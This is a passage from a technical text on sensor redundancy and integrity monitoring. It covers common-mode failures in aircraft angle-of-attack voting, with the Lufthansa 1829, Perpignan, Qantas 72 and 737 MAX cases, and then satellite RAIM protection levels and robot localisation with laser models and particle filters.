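The calculated speed depends on the square root of the weight, so a 4% error in the weight produces only a 2% error in the speed, or 5 knots at 250 knots. Airbus puts the overall accuracy at plus or minus 15 knots. That is coarse but good enough to check a pitot tube. Before the upgrade, the autopilot needed two consistent airspeed sources. With the upgrade, it can stay on after two of the three sources have failed, because the software can check the remaining one against the calculated speed.

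The calculated backup speed does not depend on the pitot tubes, but it does depend on the angle-of-attack sensors. If those sensors freeze, the backup speed will be wrong as well.

### Failures with a shared cause

Voting among three sensors works only if at least two are right, so its value depends on how often two fail together. Suppose each sensor has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given trip. If the failures are independent, the chance that a particular pair fails together is 0.001², or one in a million. There are three pairs, so the system loses its majority on about three trips in a million.

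Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as ice or an error in their shared software. This happens on 0.05 × 0.001 of trips, or 50 in a million. Independent failures add about 2.7 in a million, so common-mode failures account for about 95% of the total.

| Arrangement | Failures per million trips, all independent | Failures per million trips, 5% shared |
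|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 53 |
| Majority of five | 0.01 | 50 |

Adding two more sensors makes almost no difference when some failures have a shared cause. Halving the fraction of such failures to 2.5% would help far more, cutting the three-sensor system's failures from 53 to about 28 per million. Common-mode failure is the larger risk once that fraction exceeds about 0.3%.

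### Two frozen vanes against a working third

Airliners measure angle of attack with small weathervanes on the fuselage. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers on an Airbus lower the nose before that happens. A320-family aircraft have three of these vanes.

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three vanes, 1 and 2, froze. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, the computers compared each vane's reading with the mean of all three and rejected any vane that deviated by more than a threshold. But as long as vanes 1 and 2 both passed this check, the computers used only those two in their calculations. The working third vane therefore had no influence on the controls even before the computers rejected it.

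The vanes had frozen at about 4.5 degrees, a normal angle for that part of the climb. The protection activates at a lower angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and at 67.5% of that speed the threshold was 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected vane 3, the only accurate one. The commander then pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

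The fault display also pointed to vane 3. Technicians on the ground suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off the air data unit connected to that vane. The crew switched it off, saw no change and turned it on again. After looking at the values, the technicians suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. About 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they changed to a mode without the stall protection, and the commander no longer had to hold the stick back.

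Six years earlier, the same two vanes had frozen on an A320 near Perpignan in France. The French investigators, the BEA, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering the vanes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of their final report. Water got inside and froze at cruising altitude, fixing the vanes at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. The BEA's *Information Sheet I* reports that they stayed there for the rest of the flight.

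The crew then slowed down at about 4,000 feet to check that the stall protection worked, although the manual required at least 10,000 feet. The protection never activated. Vane 3 set off the stall warning at 99 knots, but the captain lost control and all seven people on board died.

The A320 and A321 are closely related designs, so the same preference for vanes 1 and 2 probably explains why the protection stayed off. The correct angle was available on board and triggered the warning, but apparently had no effect on the protection. On each aircraft, two vanes had frozen near 4 degrees. That angle is close to the limit at high speed, so the protection activated on the Lufthansa flight when the crew didn't need it. At low speed it is well below the limit, so the protection stayed off when the Perpignan crew needed it.

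In December 2014, Airbus told crews facing an unwanted dive of this kind to switch off two of the three air data units, which disables the protection, and the European regulator made the procedure mandatory. The lasting fixes addressed both the shared cause and its detection. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributes the 2014 jam to water freezing under a part of the vane called the slinger. A later order published by the department required airlines to replace certain vanes. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016) required new flight computer software that was better at detecting blocked vanes, including several at once. Reports of further multiple blockages led to another order, also published by the Department of Transportation, that required a further software upgrade.

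Voting can't detect two vanes frozen at similar angles, but checking each vane's readings over time can. A vane is suspect if its reading stays exactly the same while the aircraft changes speed and pitch, whatever the other vanes read.

The computers that compare the vanes can have faults too. After an A320 pitched down without a command, the FAA (2026) required airlines to replace or modify affected computers of this type.

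### How one faulty unit got past the vote on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to produce false spikes. The aircraft twice pitched down on its own, even though the other two units were working normally and should have easily outvoted the faulty one.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains why the flight computers treated angle of attack differently from most measurements, for which they used the median of the three units' values. Vane 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes could be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. This happened on a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, when the software still used the A320's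 algorithm.

Airbus redesigned the algorithm to average the readings from vanes 1 and 2, which are on opposite sides of the aircraft. If either reading differed too much from the median of all three vanes, the computer held its last good value for 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value during manoeuvres. The computer then accepted one new sample without comparing it with the median.

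This worked for nearly every fault. If a vane reading stayed wrong for more than a second, the computer rejected the unit before the 1.2 seconds were up. A single brief spike had passed by then. The method failed when a second spike was present exactly as the 1.2 seconds ended. In the manufacturer's simulation of the first dive, unit 1 supplied 50.6 degrees and unit 2 supplied 2.3, for an average of about 26. The median of the three would have stayed close to 2.3. The computers commanded a dive for less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

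The spikes also disrupted the computers' self-checks. Each computer had two channels that made the same calculations and compared the results. The channels sampled the air data at slightly different times, so they received different values from the same faulty unit. The comparison then shut down functions in computers whose hardware was working properly, and after the second dive the aircraft fell back to a control mode with fewer protections. Different teams had written the software for the two channels to avoid common errors, but they had worked from the same specification, so this could not protect against a flaw in the algorithm itself.

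According to ATSB (2011), the new software still averages vanes 1 and 2 but no longer has the 1.2-second memory. It adds consistency checks across the three vanes and checks each one for oscillation. If a vane fails the oscillation check, the software rejects its air data unit for the rest of the flight.

Airbus had missed the possibility of two well-timed spikes, but it had foreseen that two wrong vanes could outvote a correct one. It put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour, using failure analyses from the makers of the air data units. The company had identified the same scenario for the A320, the family on which two vanes later froze together twice. A shared cause can easily undermine such a figure. If vane failures were independent, a rate of about 18 per million hours for each vane would be low enough to meet the target. If 5% of those failures had a shared cause, two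 vanes would fail together about 900 times as often as the target allows. (These rates are illustrative, not measured.)

### One vane at a time on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two vanes, but a control function called MCAS originally used only one at a time. When that vane gave a falsely high angle, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. This contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The conclusions of the regulator's own review, FAA (2022), list reliance on a single vane as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

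The new software uses both vanes. According to Boeing's *737 max software updates*, MCAS does not activate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required airlines to install new flight control software and test the vane system.

Comparing two vanes can reveal a disagreement but not which vane is wrong. That is enough for MCAS, which can be left off when the vanes disagree because the aircraft can fly without it. It would not work for a function the aircraft needs continuously. On any aircraft with only two vanes, the comparison would also miss the fault if both froze at the same angle.

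### Can a map count as a voter?

Glare or heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time, but neither affects a stored map. Most of the risk comes from causes that make sensors fail together, so a source that fails for different reasons can be more useful than another copy of the same sensor.

A map can break a tie between sensors. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example, whose map gives a 2% chance that the corridor is blocked, has two independent sensors with the same error rates as its original one. One reports "blocked" and the other "open". Without the map, and starting from even odds, the probability of a blockage would be 83%, because these sensors miss blockages more often than they falsely report them. With the map, the probability is about 9%. Two "blocked" reports would still outweigh the map.

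These figures treat the map as a prior probability, which is better than giving it one vote out of three because its reliability varies. During building work, the chance of a blockage might be 20%. The same disagreement between the sensors would then leave the probability at about 55%, so the map would not help resolve it. For some questions, the map should be ignored. An ordinary map does not record people, so an empty space on it is no evidence against a lidar detection of a pedestrian there.

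Map errors also last longer than spikes in sensor data, which pass in a moment. A stale map entry misleads the robot on every visit until someone corrects it. Every robot with a copy of the map has the same error, so an entire fleet can fail at the same spot.

A subtler problem arises when the robot has used the map to work out its position. Suppose a wall is 10 m from the start of a corridor, but the map puts it at 10.5 m. The robot is at 6 m. Its lidar and ultrasonic sensor both correctly measure 4 m to the wall, and subtracting that from the map's figure puts the robot at 6.5 m. The wheel counters correctly give 6 m, but a majority vote rejects that estimate because the other two share the map's error.

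Both range sensors work correctly, and adding a third would only add another wrong vote. An innovation test would not detect the error either. At the estimated position of 6.5 m, the map predicts a range of 4 m, which matches what the sensors measure because the error in the position cancels the error in the map. When the system votes on position, it should therefore count the map and all the sensors matched to it as one source. To detect the error, the robot needs evidence that does not depend on the misplaced wall, such as its wheel counters, a satellite position or another landmark that the map places correctly.

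## How can a system bound the error it failed to detect?

Every check described so far lets some errors through. A gate passes any fault small enough to look like noise, and a vote passes any fault that most of the sensors share. So a robot can pass all its checks and still be wrong about where it is. Before it drives through a narrow doorway, it needs an upper limit on how far off its position estimate could be. Civil aviation developed a way to calculate such a limit for satellite navigation, where the property the limit protects is called integrity.

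### Alert limits, protection levels and integrity risk

The alert limit is the largest position error that is safe for the task. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2012) gives a vertical alert limit of 35 m for one type of satellite-guided approach, which lets pilots descend to 200 feet before they need to see the runway. If the error exceeds the limit, the system must warn the pilot within seconds. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the limit without a warning in that time. For these approaches, it must stay below about one in ten million.

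A receiver can't measure its own position error, so it calculates a protection level, a bound that the true error exceeds only with a stated, very small probability. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the aircraft may rely on the position. Otherwise the system reports that it is unavailable, and the pilot uses other instruments.

The table shows what can happen with an alert limit of 35 m.

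| Protection level | True error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 3 m | Normal operation |
| 20 m | 25 m | Misleading: the bound is wrong, but the error is still safe |
| 20 m | 40 m | Hazardously misleading: the error is unsafe and there is no warning |
| 50 m | Any | Unavailable |

A system can be unavailable even when it is accurate to within a metre, and the result is an inconvenience, such as a diversion to another airport. When a system is hazardously misleading, the pilot has no reason to stop trusting it, so the integrity requirement limits how often that can happen. A designer could easily meet this requirement by inflating the protection level, but the system would then be unavailable much of the time.

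### How a satellite receiver checks itself

Aircraft have used receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) since the mid-1990s. A receiver measures its distance to each satellite by timing the signal. Its clock is slightly off, which changes every measured distance by the same amount, so the receiver has to solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and the clock error.

Four satellites give four equations, which have an exact solution even if one of the distances is badly wrong. The receiver then computes a wrong position that fits all four distances perfectly. A fifth satellite makes a fault detectable, because five distances generally won't fit any single position if one of them is wrong. The receiver still can't tell which satellite is at fault, because the remaining four fit exactly whichever one it leaves out.

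Detecting a fault takes five satellites and excluding it takes six, assuming a single fault and satellites well spread across the sky. When one of six satellites is left out, the remaining five agree only if the excluded one was faulty.

The basic form of RAIM works in four steps.

1. The receiver finds the position and clock error that best fit all the distances, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.
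2. It calculates what each distance should be at that position and subtracts this from the measured distance.
3. It applies a chi-square test to these residuals, with n − 4 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of satellites.
4. If the residuals pass, it calculates a protection level. If they fail, it tries to exclude a satellite or raises an alert.

This test uses the satellites in view to calculate the expected distances, so a drifted position estimate can't make it reject good satellites, as can happen with a navigation filter's innovation test.

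The last step has to allow for faults that the test missed. A wrong distance partly shifts the position and partly shows up as a misfit, and the proportions depend on geometry. If several satellites lie in roughly the same direction, an error in one conflicts with the others and produces a large misfit. If a satellite is the only one in its part of the sky, the position can shift to accommodate most of the error. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, apply the standard formula to a camera system:

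PL = g λ + k σ

The factor g is the largest ratio of position error to misfit that any of the faults under consideration can produce. λ is the largest misfit that the test could fail to detect with more than the permitted probability, and k σ allows for ordinary noise. Without some restriction on the faults, the protection level would be infinite, because errors in all the measurements can combine to shift the position by any amount without causing a misfit.

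### Solution separation

Advanced RAIM extends the method to vertical guidance, to several satellite constellations and to more than one fault at a time. The version Blanch and colleagues specify uses solution separation, in which the receiver calculates its position from all the satellites and then recalculates it leaving out each satellite in turn. It also leaves out pairs or larger groups if their joint failure is likely enough to matter.

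Suppose satellite k is faulty. The position calculated without it contains only noise. The error of the full position can't exceed the gap between the two positions plus the error of the position without k. The receiver can measure the gap, and it raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold. If there is no alarm, both parts have a limit:

Tₖ = K_fa σ_ss,k

PLₖ = Tₖ + K_md σₖ

The separation standard deviation σ_ss,k measures how much noise alone would make the positions calculated with and without satellite k differ, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the position without satellite k. The multiplier K_fa sets the false alarm rate, and K_md sets the chance that noise in the remaining satellites pushes the position error past the bound. The receiver repeats the calculation for every fault on its list and, in this simple form, takes the largest result. The calculation doesn't use the size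 of the fault, so the receiver doesn't need to estimate it.

The list of faults to check depends on how often satellites fail. The receiver can't determine this itself, so ground stations supply the rates in an integrity support message. Blanch and colleagues consider 20 satellites, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a fault during an approach. The chance of three or more independent faults at once is about 1.3 in a billion, small enough to leave out. That leaves 20 single faults and 190 pairs to check. The message also gives the probability that one cause affects a whole constellation, and the receiver covers that case by calculating a position without that constellation.

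If a gap exceeds its threshold, the receiver looks for satellites to exclude so that the rest agree. It might exclude the wrong one, so exclusion raises the integrity risk even as it makes interruptions less likely. Joerger and Pervan calculate this increase in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*. Blanch and colleagues allow for a wrong exclusion by giving more weight, in the new protection level, to any other satellite that could explain the disagreement equally well.

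They also keep the chi-square test as a sanity check. If it fails while every separation test passes, the satellite measurements are inconsistent in a way that none of the listed faults explains. The receiver then treats its protection level as invalid and does not attempt an exclusion.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose four sensors measure how far a robot has travelled along a corridor. Each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the alert limit is 5 m. The robot averages the four readings, so its estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5 m. Leaving out one sensor raises this to 1/√3 = 0.577 m. The difference between the two estimates has a variance of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 m², so its standard deviation is 0.289 m.

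With a false alarm multiplier of 4 and a missed detection multiplier of 5,

T = 4 × 0.289 = 1.15 m

PL = 1.15 + 5 × 0.577 = 4.0 m

This error bound is within the alert limit, so the robot can use its position estimate. If one sensor drops out, the same calculation gives a different result.

| Working sensors | σ with one left out | Separation σ | Threshold | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
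| 5 | 0.5 m | 0.224 m | 0.89 m | 3.4 m | Available |
| 4 | 0.577 m | 0.289 m | 1.15 m | 4.0 m | Available |
| 3 | 0.707 m | 0.408 m | 1.63 m | 5.2 m | Unavailable |

With three sensors, the robot must declare its position unavailable even if all three are working correctly, because two sensors are too few to bound the position error if the third is wrong. This is true even though the average of the three has a standard deviation of only 0.58 m.

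Suppose one of the four sensors reads 4 m too far. Ignoring noise, the average of all four moves by 1 m and the average of the other three doesn't change. The 1 m gap between them is below the threshold, so the system raises no alarm, and the robot's position estimate is off by 1 m. The protection level of 4.0 m covers that error. A 6 m fault would produce a gap of 1.5 m and trigger the alarm.

A bound that ignored faults would be 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m. That is the kind of bound a Kalman filter's covariance provides.

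### From satellites to landmarks

Robots often work indoors or among tall buildings, where satellite signals are poor. Many locate themselves by measuring the range and direction to landmarks on a map, such as tree trunks or lamp posts, and feeding these measurements into an extended Kalman filter. The landmarks play much the same role as satellites.

Duenas Arana, Abdul Hafez and colleagues (2019), in *Recursive Integrity Monitoring for Mobile Robot Localization Safety*, adapted RAIM to this setting. In their model, a fault occurs when the software matches something it has detected to a landmark that didn't produce it. For example, a pedestrian might be standing in front of a lamp post, or someone might have put up a new post since the survey. They assume this happens independently for each landmark with a probability of about one in 1,000, a figure to be measured in limited experiments.

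A filter carries old faults forward, so the software also has to account for faults in earlier readings. With ten landmarks in view over five updates, 50 matches could be wrong, and there is about a 5% chance that at least one is. Solution separation would need a separate Kalman filter for each possibility, which means 50 for single faults and 1,225 for pairs.

Duenas Arana and colleagues avoid this by running one filter and adding up its squared, scaled innovations over a short window. For each combination of faults, they then find the errors that would do the most harm without setting off the alarm. The worst error is of intermediate size, because small errors do little harm and very large ones set off the alarm. An exact formula gives the direction of the worst fault, and a numerical search finds its size. Because they always use the worst case, they don't need to assume anything about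 how a mismatched landmark affects the filter. The search treats any error left from before the window as one more unknown.

In a simulation with a 1 m alert limit, longer windows lowered the integrity risk but required more computation. The risk peaked as the robot passed from widely spaced landmarks to closely spaced ones, where the geometry was poor. In data from a real vehicle among trees, cutting the lidar's range from 25 m to 20 m raised the calculated risk significantly because fewer trunks were in view.

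### Matching a landmark to the wrong map feature

Even if nothing has changed since the map was made, the software can confuse two landmarks that stand close together. The usual method picks the match with the smallest squared innovation (the difference between the actual and predicted measurements), scaled by its uncertainty. Safety also requires a limit on how often that choice is wrong.

Joerger, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization*, start from a cautious bound:

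P(hazard) ≤ 1 − [1 − P(error > limit | all matches correct)] × P(all matches correct)

This counts every wrong match as a hazard, however small its effect. The last term covers every update since the filter started, so it can only fall. If each update had a one in a million chance of a wrong match, the chance of at least one wrong match would reach 3.5% within an hour at ten updates a second.

The bound is therefore useful only if the limit on wrong matches is very tight. Swapping two landmarks shifts the innovation in a direction that the software can predict from the map. Joerger and colleagues use that direction as well as the innovation's size, measuring how far the innovation extends along the average shift that wrong matches would cause.

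The test used a rover circling four cylinders indoors, with an alert limit of 0.25 m. The older method's bound on the probability of an undetected error above that limit reached one in ten within 3 seconds, which is too high to be useful. The new bound stayed below one in 100,000 throughout.

Joerger and colleagues also drove a vehicle through a city for 130 seconds, with a limit of 0.35 m, and again the new bound was orders of magnitude lower. At one point, the software had trouble tracking a cluster of temporary construction posts, which left it with poor landmark geometry. The filter's uncertainty estimate grew, so the position might have become unavailable, but it was not misleading. The derivation assumes that the software detects exactly the landmarks on the map. They handled extra and missing landmarks with separate routines from earlier work.

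Other localisation methods match a whole lidar scan to the map without picking out landmarks. In *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU*, Hassani and Joerger (2023) call rigorous risk calculation for such methods an unsolved problem, so they use landmarks. *Spherical Grid-Based IMU/Lidar Localization and Uncertainty Evaluation Using Signal Quantization* (2025) has since made some progress by deriving an analytical error bound for a method that sorts lidar data into a spherical grid.

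### How tight the limits are for cars

A car has much less room for error than an aircraft on approach. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) derived alert limits for Ford from US lane widths, road curvature and vehicle sizes, on the principle that the car must always be able to confirm it is within its lane.

| Road | Sideways limit | Lengthwise limit | Heading limit |
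|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.57 m | 1.40 m | 1.5° |
| Local street | 0.29 m | 0.29 m | 0.5° |

One proposed target for integrity risk is about one failure in 100 million hours of driving, similar to figures in aviation and rail. It comes from aiming for roads 100 times safer than today's and dividing the permitted risk among the car's systems.

On freeways, they also require the sideways error to stay within 0.20 m for 95% of the time. If errors were Gaussian, the standard deviation would be 0.10 m, and the alert limit would be about 5.6 standard deviations away. Errors would exceed that limit about twice in 100 million samples, so good everyday accuracy would nearly meet the target by itself. In practice, large errors are more likely to come from faults, which don't follow the Gaussian curve.

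Road testing can't easily confirm such a low rate, because a fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would average only about one failure every 14 months. The evidence has to come largely from a model, which depends on the fault rates put into it. Some analyses leave faults out for now. *Fault-Free Integrity of Urban Driverless Vehicle Navigation with Multi-Sensor Integration* (2024), for example, does so in studying navigation in downtown Chicago with satellites, inertial sensors and local landmarks.

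Standards bodies are adopting the framework anyway. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) reports that the mobile phone standards group 3GPP included integrity for cellular positioning in its Release 18 specification.

### Bounds for cameras and lidar

Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for an aircraft that finds its position from a camera image of the runway. A neural network marks known points, such as the runway's corners, and the software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best match where those points appear in the image. Each point gives a horizontal and a vertical measurement, so four corners give eight measurements for the six unknowns in position and orientation. That is enough to cover a fault in one corner but not in two.

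In their simulation, the camera was 1 km from a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, and each measurement had one pixel of noise. With only the runway's four corners, the protection level along the direction of flight was over 400 m. With 30 points along the runway's edges, it fell below 26 m. At 2 km with four corners, knowing the aircraft's orientation from another instrument cut the same protection level from over 700 m to under 140 m. This helps because, from straight ahead, a change in distance looks almost the same as a change in pitch, so the camera alone can't separate them well.

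These figures assume that each point has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty and that faults are independent. Years of monitoring support such fault probabilities for satellites, but Bruvik and colleagues note that nobody has a comparable calibrated figure for a neural network's points. They say operational use would require a limit on the deployed network's fault rate and a check of its stated uncertainties. Independence is also doubtful, since glare or a misidentified runway edge could displace several points together.

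Image matching has a related weakness, because the software can always find a best match, even when every match is bad. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) discusses this for taxiing aircraft that compare painted markings with a map. A long painted line fixes the aircraft's position sideways but not along the line, while a painted number fixes both. A high-integrity system has to recognise this difference and also when the best match contains no useful information.

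Work on lidar has begun to include the map's errors in the bound. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) represents each source of error as an ellipsoid that is supposed to contain it. The global protection level is the sum of an ellipsoid for the map, one for the robot's position within the map, and one for the effects of linear approximation. This method needs no fault probabilities, but a wall that someone has moved by 2 m could still lie far outside the map's ellipsoid.

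*AMISS* (2026) deals with map faults more directly, for vehicles that navigate by comparing the magnetic field around them with a stored magnetic map. It extends solution separation from faults in individual readings to faults in whole sections of the map, but it still needs a probability for each of these faults.

Some of the newest work sets strict conditions for what counts as a protection level. In *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026), the bound is valid only if every separation test passes, the unmonitored risk is within budget and the numerical results are sound. The software compares the bound with the alert limit only after it meets these conditions. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on positioning in road tunnels, reserves the term "protection level" for bounds with evidence of how often they contain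 the true error, how often they wrongly indicate safety and how quickly the system gives a warning. It calls its own figure a "candidate" bound until that evidence is available.

### Faults with no known rate

The multiplier of 5 in the corridor example was a fixed choice. Advanced RAIM instead finds the protection level at which the risks from all the listed faults add up to the permitted total. Leaving out small allowances for bias, the equation is

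2 Q(PL/σ₀) + Σₖ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = I

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the full estimate, pₖ is the probability of fault k, and Q(u) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds u. The term I is the permitted risk minus the probability of faults the system doesn't monitor.

The table applies this to the four corridor sensors, with a permitted risk of one in ten million per trip and the same false alarm multiplier of 4. It covers every combination of faults except all four sensors failing at once, which would leave no good sensor to compare with.

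| Assumption | Protection level |
|---|---|
| Each sensor fails independently on one trip in 10,000 | 3.2 m |
| Each sensor fails independently on one trip in 100 | 5.5 m |
| An attacker always controls one sensor, and the others fail on one trip in 10,000 | 4.4 m |
| Each sensor fails on one trip in 10,000, but 5% of failures affect all four | None exists |

If the true rate is one in 100 and the designer assumes one in 10,000, the robot will report 3.2 m and carry on when it should have declared itself unavailable.

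A system can sometimes bound its error without knowing how often a fault occurs. A designer who can't estimate how often someone will tamper with a sensor can assume it happens on every trip. Even then, the protection level stays within the 5 m limit if the attacker can reach only one sensor.

Solution separation, like voting, fails when a fault affects every sensor. In the last row, such a fault occurs on five trips in a million, 50 times the permitted risk, and no protection level can make up for that. If all four readings shift together, the gaps stay at zero and the robot still reports a bound of a few metres. An attacker who imitates all of a receiver's satellites could cause this, as could a map whose landmarks are all displaced by the same amount.

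Changes to a street fall between these cases. One new post is a single fault, which the landmark methods can cover. Roadworks can move kerbs, posts and signs together, so the assumption of independent faults fails where the map is least reliable. A fleet of cars could count such changes and estimate an average rate for a city, but that average would overstate the rate for most streets on most days and greatly understate it for a street where a crew is at work.

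## How does a robot tell a changed world from a mistaken position?

A car's laser scans can disagree with its map because roadworks have shifted a kerb by half a metre, or because the car's position estimate is half a metre off. The car should correct only the map in the first case and only the position estimate in the second. The worst mistake is to correct the map from a wrong position, because the new map then agrees with that position and the scans no longer show the error.

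Some research avoids this difficulty. *Language-Driven Semantic Change Detection in Urban Maps via Multi-Modal Deep Learning*, by Liu, Gao and Mohanty, compares simulated street scenes from identical viewpoints. But a working robot has to use the same scans to estimate its position and judge the map.

### How the standard laser model handles unexpected objects

A laser scanner measures distance along many beams. For any candidate position, the software can trace each beam across the map to the nearest mapped surface, which gives an expected distance z*. Thrun (2005), in *Probabilistic robotics*, models the actual reading as a mixture of four outcomes:

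- **Hit:** the beam reaches the mapped surface, and the reading follows a narrow Gaussian around z*.
- **Short reading:** something that is not on the map, often a person, blocks the beam. The probability falls exponentially with distance, because near objects hide far ones, and it is zero beyond z*.
- **Maximum range:** the scanner detects no reflection and returns its largest value. Black surfaces can cause this, as can bright sunlight.
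- **Random:** the reading has no explanation and could be anything within range.

The probability density of a reading z is the weighted sum

p(z) = w_hit p_hit(z) + w_short p_short(z) + w_max p_max(z) + w_rand p_rand(z)

Suppose the weights are 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%. The scanner's range is 10 m, hits have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the short-reading density decays at a rate of 0.5 per metre. At the robot's true position, the map puts a wall 5 m away, but the scanner reads 3 m. The model gives this reading a density of about 0.02. At another position, 3 m from a wall, the density would be about 3.2, or 170 times as high. The reading therefore counts heavily against the true position, but with a Gaussian alone the ratio would have been about 10⁸⁷, enough for a single odd reading to rule that position out.

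The model gives much less protection against a crowd, because it multiplies the densities of all the beams together, as if their errors were independent. If ten beams hit people standing in a row 3 m away, the ratio grows to about 10²². The people are still there for the next scan, so the robot becomes more certain each time that it is facing a wall.

The software can therefore discard readings that unexpected objects probably caused. Bayes' rule gives

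P(short | z) = w_short p_short(z) / p(z)

The probability that the 3 m reading is "short" is about 95%. In practice, the software averages this probability over all the positions the robot could still be in and rejects the reading if the average exceeds a threshold. It keeps a reading of 7 m, which is 2 m beyond the wall and so has no chance of being "short".

The asymmetry is deliberate. People make readings shorter than expected, but a reading that is too long means the beam went through a place where the map has a wall. That is evidence that the robot is somewhere else, or that the wall has gone. (Over Atlas crater, Hakuto-R's rangefinder also gave longer readings than expected, so a filter of this kind would have kept them.)

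### Two filters in a crowded museum

Fox and colleagues tested how much this asymmetry matters by running two filters on 4.8 hours of data from Rhino, one of their museum tour-guide robots. For long stretches, visitors corrupted more than half of the laser readings. One filter kept only readings that made the position estimate more certain. The other removed readings that had a more than 99% probability of being shorter than expected.

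In another test, they edited the data to simulate someone picking the robot up, turning it 90 to 270 degrees and putting it down up to a metre away.

| | No filter | Keep confirming readings | Remove short readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time lost, original data | 26.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Share of time lost, with displacements | 39.5% | 72.8% | 7.8% |
| Average time to recover | 269 s | 1,310 s | 235 s |

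The two filters tracked the robot equally well while the estimate was right. Once it was wrong, the first filter discarded the evidence of the error, much as an overconfident Kalman filter rejects good data. The recovery time of 1,310 seconds has a wide margin of error, but the difference in time lost is too large to be due to chance. Rhino had used the first filter in the museum, where a localisation error led to a collision with an obstacle its sensors couldn't detect. Fox and colleagues developed the second filter in response.

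Moved furniture is harder to handle than people. If someone moves a cupboard across a room, beams that hit it in its new place give distances shorter than the map predicts, and the filter removes them. But the filter keeps beams that pass through the cupboard's old place and give distances longer than predicted, so they count against the robot's correct position. One remedy is to leave furniture off the map. Fox and colleagues gave a robot a map showing only the outline of an office building, so desks and chairs could produce only short readings. This works as long as enough beams still reach the walls.

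Other sensors, such as cameras, may not have this asymmetry, and a filter might reject every surprising reading. For these cases, Thrun suggests limiting the fraction of readings that the filter may treat as corrupted.

### How a particle filter detects that it is lost

Many robots represent their possible positions as a few thousand guesses, called particles. When the robot moves, the software moves every particle by the same amount plus a small random error. It then weights each particle by how well the latest scan fits the map from that position, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so the particles concentrate around the positions that fit best.

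After a while, all the particles are in one cluster. If someone then carries the robot to another room, there are no particles near its true position, and redrawing can only copy the ones that exist. A method called Augmented Monte Carlo Localization adds random guesses when the match gets worse. It keeps two running averages of match quality, w_fast, which follows the last few scans, and w_slow, which changes much more gradually. It replaces each particle with a random one with probability

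max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow)

Suppose each new scan moves the fast average 10% of the way to the current match quality and the slow average 1% of the way. The quality has long been 1.0, then drops to 0.2 and stays there. After one bad scan, only 7% of the new particles are random, so a momentary glitch does little damage. The share rises to 48% after ten scans and peaks at about 71% after 40.

The random guesses can show why the match is bad, which the drop in quality alone doesn't. If the robot is in another room, a guess that lands near its true position will fit the scan far better than the old cluster, and copies of that guess will soon replace the cluster. If someone has rearranged the furniture, probably no guess will fit much better than the old position, so the cluster remains.

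Thrun describes how this worked on a legged robot in a soccer competition, where referees often moved robots during play. The field measured 3 × 2 m and had six coloured markers around it. When the robot saw its first marker after being moved, the software added no random guesses, because the fast average was still high. Several sightings later, it had added enough guesses to find the new position. It placed them only where the robot could have seen the marker, which is far more efficient than scattering them over the whole map.

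The method fails when corridors look identical. If someone carries the robot from one corridor to an identical one, its sensor readings still match the map just as well, so the software adds no guesses about its position. Even if it did, guesses in both corridors would fit equally well. Fox and colleagues found that a robot in a symmetrical office corridor could not work out its position until it entered a room.

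A different failure can occur when most of the furniture in a room has moved. Even at the robot's true position, the scan then matches little of the map except the walls, and a wrong position may fit better by chance. The slow average also adapts to the poor match, so in the example above, the share of random guesses falls to about 16% after 300 bad scans. That drop is appropriate if the furniture moved, but not if the robot is still lost.

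### How many readings should it take to change the map?

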